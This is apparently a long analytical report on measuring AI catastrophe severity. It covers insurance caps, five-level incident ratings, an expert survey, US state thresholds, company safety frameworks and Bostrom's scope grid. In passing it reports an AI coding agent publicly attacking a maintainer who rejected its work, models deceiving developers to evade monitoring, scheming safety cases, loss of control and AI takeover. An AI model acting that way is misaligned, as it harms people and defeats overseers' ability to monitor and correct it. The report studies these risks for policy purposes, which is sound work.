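Lloyd's has published scenarios for attacks on systems that an AI-assisted attacker might target. *Business Blackout* (2015), which Lloyd's produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes malware that damages 50 generators and cuts off electricity to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The scenario does not depend on AI. The economic loss is $243 billion, of which insurers pay $21.4 billion. In the most extreme version, the economic loss is more than $1 trillion and insurers pay $71.1 billion. Insurers cover less than a tenth of the loss in both versions, and a smaller share in the extreme one.

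In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payments system. The expected cost is $3.5 trillion of world output over five years, and the scenario's three versions range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Uddagiri puts total cyber insurance premiums for 2025 at close to $15 billion, so the expected loss equals more than 200 years of premiums at that level.

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a possible source of such correlated claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper also reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that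 time. Berkley's exclusion, for policies such as directors' liability, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. If an insurer adopts it at renewal, a chatbot error that would have produced an insured loss a week earlier could produce none, even though the harm to the victim is the same.

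Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies, underwritten by Lloyd's insurers, that cover legal claims over AI tools that underperform. The amounts are small beside the losses in the Lloyd's scenarios. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. $300 million is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion cost of the attack on payment systems, one of the seven outcomes.

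### Where the money runs out

An insured loss can also go unpaid. If the insurer of Portfolio B has $1 billion, it pays $1 billion in the worst year whether claims come to $5.5 billion or $55 billion. Payments by the whole industry also stop rising with the harm above some total, because insurers' capital is limited. Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. Ordinary insurers hold their own capital, but much of it backs other risks, including car accidents and house fires.

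The table applies both measures to the seven outcomes, on the assumptions that a cyberattack caused each one, that the UK bears losses in proportion to its 3.3 percent share of world output, and that financial loss alone determines the Centre's category.

| No. | Outcome | UK loss | Category by money | What insurers could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | £0.5 billion | 2 | At most $20 billion |
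| 2 | Grid failure | £25 billion | 5 | About $70 billion, at the *Business Blackout* ratio |
| 3 | Pandemic | £370 billion | 5 | Up to their available capital |
| 4 | Global collapse | No figure set | 5 | Up to their available capital |
| 5 | Extinction | All output | 5 | Nothing |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | None | None | Nothing |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | No figure set | No figure set | No figure set |

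The insured loss rises from the payment attack to the grid failure, levels off when it reaches the insurance industry's capital, and falls to zero at extinction, when no one is left to make or pay a claim. Grading by the amount paid therefore gives extinction the same grade as no event, while a scale with a ceiling still puts it in the top grade.

Governments already help insurers cover some risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The federal government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, until total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. Beyond that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so the programme raises the ceiling but does not remove it. In 2022 the US Treasury asked for comments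 on whether catastrophic cyberattacks also needed a federal insurance scheme.

The Price-Anderson Act makes US nuclear reactor operators share the cost of a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any cost above that. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) draws on this precedent to propose that governments act as insurer of last resort for AI catastrophes. Developers would have to join and pay fees based on how much risk they create, as estimated by surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. The fees would help pay for safety research.

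Trout assumes that some AI risks, including existential ones, are uninsurable. The state could not compensate anyone after extinction either, so for that risk the scheme's purpose is to make developers more careful beforehand. Setting a fee for that purpose still requires a figure for how bad extinction would be. That figure can't come from claims records or insurers' capital, so whoever sets the fee has to use another source, such as the value of a statistical life.

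## Five-level severity ratings for AI incidents

Death tolls and insured losses reflect little of the harm done by fake sexual images, biased hiring decisions and leaked personal records. Researchers who catalogue AI incidents therefore rate each kind of harm separately, often on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They first used this scale to sort past incidents and later to ask experts about future ones.

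### From a list of harms to numbered levels

The scale grew out of *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a 2023 framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that lists harms without severity levels. It divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, can be observed and verified. Intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy or of democratic norms, has no physical effect or cannot be directly observed. CSET noted that data on tangible harm is more consistent and less noisy.

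In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) turned the list into a rating by writing criteria, numerical where possible, for levels of severity in ten categories: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, discriminatory treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. He applied the ratings to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems.

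*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the scale for a survey of experts. The table shows its levels for physical harm and financial loss.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
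| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

"Casualties" can include injured people, but *Global perspective AI incident management*, a set of slides with a shorter version of the scale, lists level 3 as 1 to 99 deaths.

For money, levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100. The levels for deaths are much less even. Level 3 spans a factor of about 100, level 4 a factor of 10,000, and level 5 a factor of 8,200, from 1 million deaths to all 8.2 billion people.

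The levels in the two columns also don't match when deaths are converted to dollars. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. The loss is at level 5, but 7,000 deaths are at level 4, because level 5 requires a million. Mylius meant the levels to compare incidents within a category, and did not claim that a level in one category was equivalent to the same level in another.

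### The missing $90 billion

Level 4 ends at a loss of $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so the $20 billion attack on payment systems fits neither level for financial loss. The property column has the same gap.

Saeri and colleagues created the gap between levels 4 and 5 during testing. Their draft started level 5 at $10 billion, but the six experts who tried it thought this was too low because estimates of the annual damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, already exceeded that amount. Saeri and colleagues raised the floor to $100 billion and left the top of level 4 unchanged. They considered adding a sixth level to fill the gap, but decided that it would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise.

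At least one participant's estimate fell in the gap between levels 4 and 5. Writing about discriminatory AI in hiring, insurance and lending, this expert doubted that modest precautions could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. A single year at $20 billion is too much for level 4 and too little for level 5, but five years add up to $100 billion, the minimum for level 5. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, and the scale has no rule on whether to add up the years.

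Another participant asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. This expert supposed that dozens to hundreds of people might die each year because of this. If the only realistic alternative were an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get, it would be unclear how many of those deaths to attribute to the formula.

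### How well raters agree

Thousands of incident reports are too many for people to rate by hand, so Mylius had a language model do it in two steps. The model first summarised each incident and listed the harms. It then rated their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. Spot checks suggested that about 20 percent of incidents might have a rating one or two levels away from a human's, and two levels can mean a ten-thousandfold difference in financial loss.

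The ratings now appear in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which has 13 harm categories. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. MIT warns that the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The "negligible" rating also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

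For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten categories, giving 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31, which is usually described as "fair" agreement.

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The reviewers' agreement is a low standard, though, and the comparison covered only ten incidents. Kappa can also be low when most ratings fall in one level, which is likely here because few incidents cause all ten kinds of harm. The statistic weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between level numbers, so a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 counts as much as one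 between levels 4 and 5. In the deaths column, the step from 1 to 2 adds serious injuries, while the step from 4 to 5 may add billions of deaths.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons before they revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

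For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no further precautions specific to AI and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Without further precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. With precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

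The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems whose abilities in areas such as deception, weapons design or hacking could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity if no further precautions are taken. The last column shows the mean recalculated with the top level numbered 50 instead of 5.

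| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of level 5 | Mean with level 5 numbered 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 13.2 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12.9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 11.0 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11.6 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 9.2 |

"Competitive dynamics" is a race in which companies or states release unsafe AI systems. It ties for first place on the published means, although its chance of catastrophe is nearly five percentage points lower than that of dangerous capabilities. If level 5 is assigned the number 50, competitive dynamics falls below power centralisation. Either numbering is legitimate, and the ranking by means depends on which is used, so the published chances of level 5 are more informative.

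### What the percentages mean

The 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities covers every kind of level 5 harm, not only a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told the experts to use the highest applicable level if several types of harm were possible. An expert could therefore choose level 5 because of a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or a worldwide breakdown of trust. The 12.8 percent for false information probably reflects a breakdown of trust more than deaths, but the survey did not record which harm each expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on harms that are easy to quantify, such as financial losses.

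Taking the highest level from any column also requires levels to be equivalent across categories, which Mylius declined to claim. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match. For example, they place "authoritarian lock-in", a permanent loss of democracy, at level 5 with death tolls above 1 million, but say it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. On Richardson's scale, that would be a magnitude of 8 instead of 6. Someone who considers lock-in an existential catastrophe would rate it even higher.

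The percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world frequencies. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, for which there is little historical evidence. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be more worried than other experts. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, reflects how much the average depends on who took part, but it doesn't account for errors that most participants shared.

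Forecasting tournaments, which typically reserve "catastrophe" for about 800 million deaths or more, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The two sets of estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with dam safety guidelines and conclude that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. However, dam guidelines are mainly about deaths, and many level 5 outcomes need not involve any.

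Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks also wouldn't give an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several of them, as when a company racing its competitors releases a model that helps someone build a weapon. The 10 percent line was only a convenient reference point, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of the levels could move individual risks across it.

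### The seven outcomes on the scale

The next table shows the ratings of the seven test cases by deaths, by money and by the highest level in any of the ten categories, as in the survey.

| No. | Outcome | Physical harm | Financial loss | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | 1 | None: in the gap | 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Grid failure | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Pandemic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Global collapse | 5 | No figure set | 5 |
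| 5 | Extinction | 5 | No figure set | 5 |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | 2 at most, as nobody dies | No figure set | 5 |

The payment attack rates highest in the infrastructure column, where a national collapse is level 4 and one that affects a continent is level 5. Permanent disempowerment, which was rated as harmless by deaths and money, reaches level 5 because the columns for rights and democracy include the abolition of human rights and authoritarian lock-in.

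The scale puts human extinction at level 5, along with a grid failure that kills 20,000 people. Six of the seven outcomes are at level 5, and the seventh may be too. The scale can grade a $10,000 fraud and a $1 million fraud differently, but it cannot distinguish a costly blackout from human extinction.

The categories also leave out harm to animals and to AI systems themselves, if any turn out to be capable of suffering. For the survey's questions about AI welfare, the experts had to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues therefore advise against taking the low ratings to mean that the experts considered the issue unimportant.

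### The nuclear precedent for a ceiling

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem decades earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels, each meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Level 7 starts at a release equivalent to tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second) and has no upper limit.

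The Chernobyl accident of 1986 released about 5.2 million terabecquerels on this measure. Japanese regulators estimated in 2011 that the Fukushima accident had released about a tenth as much. Both are rated level 7, and an accident a hundred times worse than Chernobyl would be too.

In 2011 the geophysicist David Smythe proposed a continuous alternative, the nuclear accident magnitude scale:

M = log10(20 × R)

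where R is the radioactivity released into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 keeps the results close to the familiar levels. For Chernobyl, 20 × 5.2 million is 104 million, so M is 8.0. A release a tenth as large has a magnitude of 7.0, and one a hundred times as large has a magnitude of 10.0.

Smythe also objected that the official scale mixes the size of an accident with its effects at particular places, which seismologists measure separately as magnitude and intensity. On his own scale, however, an accident that releases nothing has no magnitude, and radioactivity that leaks only into the sea does not count.

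A logarithmic measure works for nuclear accidents because a release can be expressed as a single quantity. Anyone who rates an AI disaster at level 5 for deaths or money could likewise publish the logarithm of the total beside the level. By deaths, the pandemic would then be 5 (7.3) and extinction 5 (9.9). Most of the other categories have only verbal descriptions at the top level, such as "global breakdown of truth and trust", which give no number to take the logarithm of.

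### Harms that stay at level 3

Gomez and colleagues use the five-level scale as part of their escalation test. Severity counts towards international escalation only at level 4 or above. Under the framework, five of the ten incidents warranted escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no international action. One of those three was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, which was outside the test's scope regardless of how many people had died.

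The chatbot conversations and the Grok images reached level 3 in several categories, but taking the highest level would rate them the same as an incident that reached level 3 in only one. Adding the levels does not work either, because an incident at level 1 in all ten categories would total 10 while causing almost no harm. Any rule for combining categories has to weigh one kind of harm against another.

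When the problem is the number of incidents, related cases can instead be rated as a group. Gomez and colleagues rated a single fake image at level 2 or 3, but millions of them together at level 4 or 5. They based this on European rules that require financial companies to add together computer failures with the same root cause. The rating then depends on which cases are included in the group, much as the magnitude of the First World War depended on whether Richardson counted it as one war or five.

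Grouping still assumes that harm comes in events. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. If chatbots harm some of their users every week in many countries, a rule that escalates severe cross-border harm would always be triggered. They propose measuring a normal rate and issuing an alert when it changes, as banks do with fraud. This would show whether the harm was getting worse, but not how severe it already was, and no baseline exists yet because companies define the harms differently.

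The scale also does not account for who is harmed. A chatbot reply that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting the rating for vulnerable groups. They point out that AI companies already try to detect users who are young or in distress but do not use that information when they grade incidents.

### Realised and potential harm

The five levels describe harm that has happened, so some alarming events look minor. In one of the ten incidents, hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The published description mentions no deaths or physical damage, so the physical and infrastructure columns would give the incident level 1, and its privacy rating would depend on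 how many people's records the hackers took. It was still escalated immediately under the framework.

Some criteria for rating AI incidents do not depend on realised harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, lists three kinds of event that lead to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. There may be little time to act, and the company that sees the event usually cannot see what follows. For example, a developer may never learn what thieves did with its model's weights. California's SB 53, by contrast, treats such a theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

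The World Health Organization has a similar rule for diseases. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS, because one case can lead to an outbreak.

Near misses are harder to grade. The exposed database belonged to Moltbook, the platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Exposing 35,000 people's details is level 3 on the privacy scale, but the potential rating of 4 to 5 depends on assumptions about what a criminal would have done with the tokens. In another incident, an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then attacked the maintainer in public. Gomez and colleagues gave both incidents an alert. The second did limited harm to one person, but the agent had apparently chosen its target itself.

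Some scales combine actual and potential harm. In an older set of categories on the AI Incident Database's website, "critical" harm means that many people died or almost died, or that financial, social or political interests suffered, or nearly suffered, serious disruption on a national or global scale. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether there were any victims. The OECD separates the two, with three grades of actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) but only two of potential harm (hazard and serious hazard). As a result, a flaw that could have killed a hundred people and one that could have killed a billion are both serious hazards.

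On the nuclear scale, a near miss that weakens a plant's safety barriers without releasing radioactivity can be rated level 3 at most. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The event was rated level 3, although a hole in the lid could have led to a much more serious accident.

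## Single thresholds in laws and company safety policies

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have set a single cut-off for harm instead of grading AI disasters by severity. Companies that train the most powerful models have duties regarding any danger that could exceed that cut-off. AI companies' own policies also tend to use a single cut-off, when they name one.

### One definition in three states

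California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to an event that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that leaves over $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must arise "from a single incident" (AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

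The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. SB 53 excludes both lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

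New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's definition almost exactly. So does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an article by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

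California and New York both lowered their thresholds from 100 people to 50 and left the $1 billion figure unchanged. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the cut-off as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. New York's original act applied to "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this term with California's.

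### Why legislators want a line

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and bars them from making materially false statements about those risks. Violations carry civil penalties, so the company and the state need a test that both can apply. Nobody could enforce these duties if the two sides first had to agree on how bad an outcome would be. With a cut-off, they can instead ask whether a model could plausibly help kill more than 50 people.

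But a model that might contribute to the grid failure creates the same duty to publish as one that might contribute to human extinction. SB 53 allows companies to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their frameworks, so it leaves any finer grading to them. A report of an actual incident must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, but it need not include the size of the harm. New York's regulators may consider an incident's severity when they decide whether to pass a report to other agencies, but the act gives them no scale for measuring it.

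SB 53 sets a lower threshold for some "critical safety incidents", which companies must report within 15 days (New York and Illinois allow 72 hours). One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures one person is therefore reportable, while a gas attack that a model helped to plan may not be if it kills 40 people, because that falls short of the 50 in the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

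The $1 billion cut-off will also represent less damage as prices rise, while the casualty cut-off stays the same. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets both cut-offs.

A threshold can also protect companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines critical harm as harm to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer that met the conditions could therefore be immune from lawsuits over a disaster with 100 victims but not over one with 99.

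### What "single incident" leaves out

If an unsupervised model stole $200 from each of six million people, the total would be $1.2 billion. But SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether this would count as one theft above the threshold or six million thefts far below it. Richardson had the same problem with wars that merge and split. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. They also describe a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both parts of the threshold.

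The list of model behaviours excludes more cases. If an AI system misread a sensor and caused a regional blackout that killed 60 people, the deaths would exceed 50, but the accident would probably not count because nobody would have attacked anything and the system would not have evaded anyone's control. However, forecasters in the LEAP survey named errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely sources of a major AI disaster.

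SB 53's monetary threshold covers only property, tangible or intangible, and the law does not specify whether lost production counts. Most of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack was lost production. The $20 billion payment attack therefore might or might not exceed the threshold, depending on how a court interpreted "property".

Permanent human disempowerment would not by itself meet SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. The law's findings list loss of control among the legislature's concerns, and evading control is one of the three behaviours listed in the definition. But the definition also requires deaths, serious injuries or property damage, and an AI takeover could leave everyone healthy and richer.

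The EU's AI Act avoids this gap by giving no figures. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

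The loss of all political rights would qualify under the third. But a single death also qualifies, so the category is even wider than California's. Gomez and colleagues also doubt that companies can apply the wording. Developers have no agreed measure of "serious harm" to health, and they would have to identify every relevant duty under EU law to tell whether an incident had breached one.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on computer failures in finance, sets several modest thresholds instead of one large one. These include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states affected, and losses above €100,000. Companies can measure all of these within days, but the rules still only sort failures into those that count and those that don't.

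### Company policies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to a single incident causing "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in lost or damaged property. Its definition follows California's SB 53 but leaves out serious injuries, so an explosion that killed 30 people and maimed 300 would exceed California's figure for people but not OpenAI's. The figures are only examples, however, because OpenAI's definition covers "severe harm" more generally.

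OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The monetary threshold is at least a hundred times California's and covers economic damage of any kind, including lost production. An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

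The higher figures may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, and in *Path to Astra* it placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes what the model can do, while the definition of severe harm only determines which abilities to track.

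Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 and since replaced, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind has used the term "severe harm" without a numerical threshold. In a 2025 paper, its researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The company's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers could not assess this claim without knowing how much harm it ruled out, so they defined severe harm as a single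 incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. That premise might be false at one threshold for severe harm and defensible at another, and without a number nobody could tell which claim the company was making. The reviewers cited two accidents as clear examples of such harm. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only CrowdStrike passes the reviewers' own $1 billion line, and on these figures neither accident comes near OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

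### The implied price of a casualty

When a threshold pairs a number of people with an amount of money, dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied price per person. For SB 53, this is $20 million per casualty ($1 billion ÷ 50). The table gives the implied price for several pairs. Where a threshold is a range or a vague quantity such as "thousands", the calculation uses the lowest figures, except for the reviewers' range of deaths.

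| Cut-off | Money | People | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's major harm event | $100 billion | 50 | $2 billion |
| OpenAI's severe harm | $100 billion | 1,000 | $100 million |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | $1 billion | 50 | $20 million |
| Early SB 53 draft, original RAISE Act | $1 billion | 100 | $10 million |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | $1 billion | 100 to 1,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
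| Global catastrophe (2008 book) | $10 trillion | 10 million | $1 million |
| Top level of the five-level AI rating | $100 billion | 1 million | $100,000 |

The highest implied price per life is 20,000 times the lowest. California's $20 million is fairly close to the US government's $14.2 million for a statistical life, but probably by coincidence. California's price doubled when legislators lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, and nothing suggests that they had changed their view of what a life is worth. Each half of a pair only has to be bad enough to trigger a duty, and nobody who wrote these pairs claimed that the two halves were equally bad.

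The implied price per death shows whether an event is likely to reach the death threshold or the financial threshold first. The grid failure costs $1 trillion and kills 20,000 people, or $50 million per death. If its deaths and losses grew in proportion, it would reach California's $1 billion threshold after 20 deaths, before it passed 50. The pandemic costs only $750,000 per death, so it would pass 50 deaths with less than $40 million lost. On the five-level AI rating, the pandemic would instead reach the top level through financial losses when about 133,000 people had died, before it reached the million deaths that the deaths column requires. A lower implied price gives financial losses more weight relative to deaths.

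Comparing events labelled as catastrophes implies an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, whether or not anyone intended it. An analyst who counts catastrophes per year and weights them equally treats 51 deaths and a $1.1 billion theft as equal.

### The UK's five bands

The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country might face, has more than one cut-off. Its 2023 edition rates the impact of each risk from 1 to 5, based on a reasonable worst-case scenario. The table gives its bands for deaths and economic cost, with the implied price per death at the lower end of each band.

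| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

Each step up the scale multiplies deaths by about five and money by ten, so the implied dollar value of a death roughly doubles at each level above the second. In the five-level AI rating, that value instead falls from $1 million at levels 3 and 4 to $100,000 at level 5.

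Both parts of California's SB 53 threshold fall in level 3 of the register, since $1 billion is about £760 million. The register therefore has two levels below that threshold and two above it. Each of its bands for deaths, except the top one, covers about 0.7 of a step on Richardson's magnitude scale. The top band starts just above magnitude 3 and, for a country of 69 million people, runs to 7.8, which would mean the death of the whole population.

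The next table applies the cut-offs and bands to the seven test cases, assuming that each outcome is a single incident involving one of the behaviours SB 53 lists, and that the UK suffers 0.8 percent of the deaths and 3.3 percent of the losses.

| No. | Outcome | SB 53 | EU serious incident | OpenAI's severe harm | UK level, deaths | UK level, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment attack | If the loss is property | Probably | No | None | 3 |
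| 2 | Grid failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | Pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Global collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | No figure set |
| 5 | Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Permanent disempowerment | No | Yes, through rights | No | None | None |
| 7 | Conditions worse than death | Probably, as injury | Yes | Probably, as injury | None | No figure set |

The grid failure would kill about 170 people in the UK, which is level 3, and cost £25 billion, which is level 5. A single cut-off hides that difference, because either the deaths or the cost would be enough to pass it. The pandemic would kill about 170,000 people in the UK and is at level 5 for both deaths and cost. Extinction is also at level 5 for both, although it would kill 400 times as many people.

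## Grids that cross scope with severity

Extra bands for deaths would separate extinction from the pandemic on the UK register, but they still wouldn't count the people who might have lived later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead graded outcomes on a grid, with one axis for whom an outcome affects and the other for how badly it affects them.

### The 2002 grid

Bostrom's first grid has three levels of scope and two of what he then called intensity, endurable and terminal. An endurable outcome may cause great destruction, but people can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal outcome kills the people it affects or irreversibly cripples them in ways that radically reduce their chance of living the life they aspire to.

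| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X |

The X marks existential risks, which are both global and terminal. A terminal outcome need not kill anyone. Bostrom's examples include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a group. An AI takeover that left everyone healthy could therefore still belong in the X cell.

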